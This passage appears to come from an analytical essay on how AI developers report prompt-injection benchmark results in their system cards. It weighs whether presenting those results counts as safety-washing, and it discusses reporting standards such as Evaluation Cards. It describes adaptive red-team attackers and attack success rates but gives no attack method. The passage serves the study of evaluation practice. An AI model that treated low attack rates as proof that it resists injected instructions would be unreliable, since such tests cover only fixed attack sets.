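These testers aren't fully independent, however. The paper on the 2026 competition has co-authors from the British and American government institutes, but also from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were among the targets. The collaboration may well have improved the tests, and the participants attacked anonymised models, so they couldn't favour one company. But Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and choose their own measures. In their view, the best current practice reaches only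 the lowest of four levels of assurance, at which outsiders still rely heavily on what the company tells them.

Gray Swan's criticism is more directly relevant to injection results. *Current State of AI Agent Security* summarizes a talk by the company's co-founder, Zou, which warned that static benchmarks "create a false sense of security" because they use prepared attacks that don't adapt. Gray Swan has a business interest in this criticism because it runs adaptive tests for developers. But Anthropic gives the same warning in its own system cards and plans to adopt the stronger version of Gray Swan's attacker, even though this will make its coding results look far worse.

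OpenAI's record on this point is mixed. It retired its older static tests as saturated, but it left scores on the harder test out of its cards for the updated GPT-5.6 Sol and for GPT-6 Astra. The omission gives customers less information, though it isn't dishonest.

Among independent writers, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that results were missing from Google's Gemini 3 card. But his complaint was about the whole card, and Google's 2025 paper on injection only partly addresses it. Schneier accepts that blocking has improved in specific cases but holds that preventing prompt injection in general is impossible, which one of his readers disputed. Schneier doesn't accuse Anthropic of overselling.

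Security specialists may have been slow to make the charge because they treat prompt injection as a security problem and judge results by whether attacks fail. Alignment researchers would be the ones to ask whether a failed attack is evidence about the model's aims, but they have mostly focused on other chapters of the cards.

### Testing the charge on two examples

Presenting an injection result should count as safety-washing only if the developer makes or implies a claim about alignment, the result doesn't support that claim, and the developer had reason to know it didn't. This is stricter than Ren and colleagues' definition because it excludes honest confusion. It also doesn't require proof of what anyone at the company intended.

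Anthropic's announcement of Opus 4.5 in November 2025 meets two of these conditions fairly clearly. The injection results didn't support a claim about the model's own aims, because they measured only whether attacks worked. Anthropic also had reason to know this, because its alignment assessments use "alignment" in close to its narrow sense and its system cards report injection results in a different chapter.

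It is less clear whether Anthropic implied that the injection results showed better alignment. The order of the paragraphs and the similar wording suggest a link, and at least one newsletter conflated the two claims. But the alignment claim had its own evidence and did not depend on the injection results. The injection claim was sound too, since Opus 4.5 also did best in the later competition. Anthropic arranged two defensible claims so that one seemed to support the other, which is careless presentation and at most a mild case of safety-washing.

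The charge is weaker against OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI wrote that Astra handles browsing and workplace settings "more responsibly", and gave better injection resistance as one of three reasons. "Responsibly" suggests something about the model's character, so a reader could infer a claim about alignment, but the other two reasons, fewer misaligned actions and safer handling of harmful requests, support that claim.

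OpenAI can also appeal to the broad sense of alignment more consistently than Anthropic can. It has used the word broadly since Operator, and it teaches resistance to injection as part of its alignment training. On that view, ignoring injected instructions does make a model slightly better aligned. Critics may reject the definition, but OpenAI didn't adopt it just for this overview. A better complaint is that the overview gives no injection rates, so readers have to take "more robust" on trust.

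The verdicts differ between these cases because a result and the claim based on it must be judged by the same sense of "alignment". A developer that measures alignment in the narrow sense can't switch to the broad sense when it has a good injection score to announce. A developer that always uses the broad sense should say so, because many readers will take "aligned" to mean that the model has no harmful aims of its own.

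### Reporting that would answer the charge

Several groups have proposed standard formats for reporting test results, which would make overstatement easier to spot. Audit Cards, proposed in 2025, would set out the context of an evaluation, including who carried it out and what access they had. STREAM, also from 2025, is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk. Readers of prompt-injection results need much the same information, although neither format was designed for prompt injection.

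Reuel and colleagues applied their Evaluation Cards to about 100,000 published results. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting that another team would need to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark, the developers had recorded none of the basic settings, while the outside groups had recorded 16.6% of them. The collection is incomplete and covers mostly capability benchmarks, so these figures don't describe the injection chapters of system cards. But the thinking setting that Gray Swan left blank shows that one missing detail can badly distort an injection result too.

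An Evaluation Card also links each score to the exact test behind it. Three organisations have published results for GPT-5 on the same set of mathematics problems, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. If developers reported prompt-injection results this way, they could not write only that a model scored 99.79%. They would have to identify the attacker, the scenarios and the scoring rule, and they should state whether safeguards were on.

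*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a separate proposal with a confusingly similar name, deals mostly with what a report should contain, but it also covers how outsiders can challenge a report after publication. It proposes that each report name any outside evaluator and link to that evaluator's assessment of the exact version tested. It also calls for a form for challenging claims, a named team that has to respond, published deadlines, and corrections when a challenge succeeds. Anthropic already does part of this by publishing corrected thinking results, and OpenAI does part of it by keeping a change log. Neither company sets a public deadline for replying to an outsider who reports an error.

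Reports can include good caveats without a new standard. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an injection test that Gray Swan ran with its Shade attacker on 85 recorded agent sessions. Right beside the test, it warns that comparisons between models need caution, because replaying a session on a different model can produce odd behaviour and Shade had trained against Claude models. *INFUSE* reports an attack rate of only 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but states that the runs hit a spending limit and stopped early, so the low rate isn't evidence of robustness.

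Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety test should also publish its correlation with capability. This would be easy for prompt injection, because Gray Swan already has scores for many developers' models and could add the figure to each update of its benchmark. If the correlation were strong, readers would have reason not to credit a developer's safety work for gains that came with a more capable model.

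Reuel and colleagues warn that complete reporting carries its own risk, because "developers may treat high completeness scores as evidence of evaluation quality". OpenAI could document every setting of its Connectors test, get a full score for completeness, and still have a test that can't distinguish between its models. Reuel and colleagues therefore give no grades or pass marks, though they admit they can't fully prevent the misreading.

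The summary is where a little more precision would help most, because many people read nothing else. In the summary of its September 2026 card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an outside injection benchmark. A version that claimed only what Gray Swan measured might read:

> On Gray Swan's fixed set of about 1,800 attacks, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, the lowest rate of any model we compared. Our injection probes were off, and fallback models answered 23% of requests.

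The new sentence is longer and less flattering, but it still includes Anthropic's good result. Readers learn from it which model Gray Swan tested, that the set of attacks was fixed, and that other models did some of the work. It also omits the word "robust", which could lead readers to assume the model would do equally well against attacks outside the set. Anthropic could then add the far worse result from its coding test with the stronger attacker.
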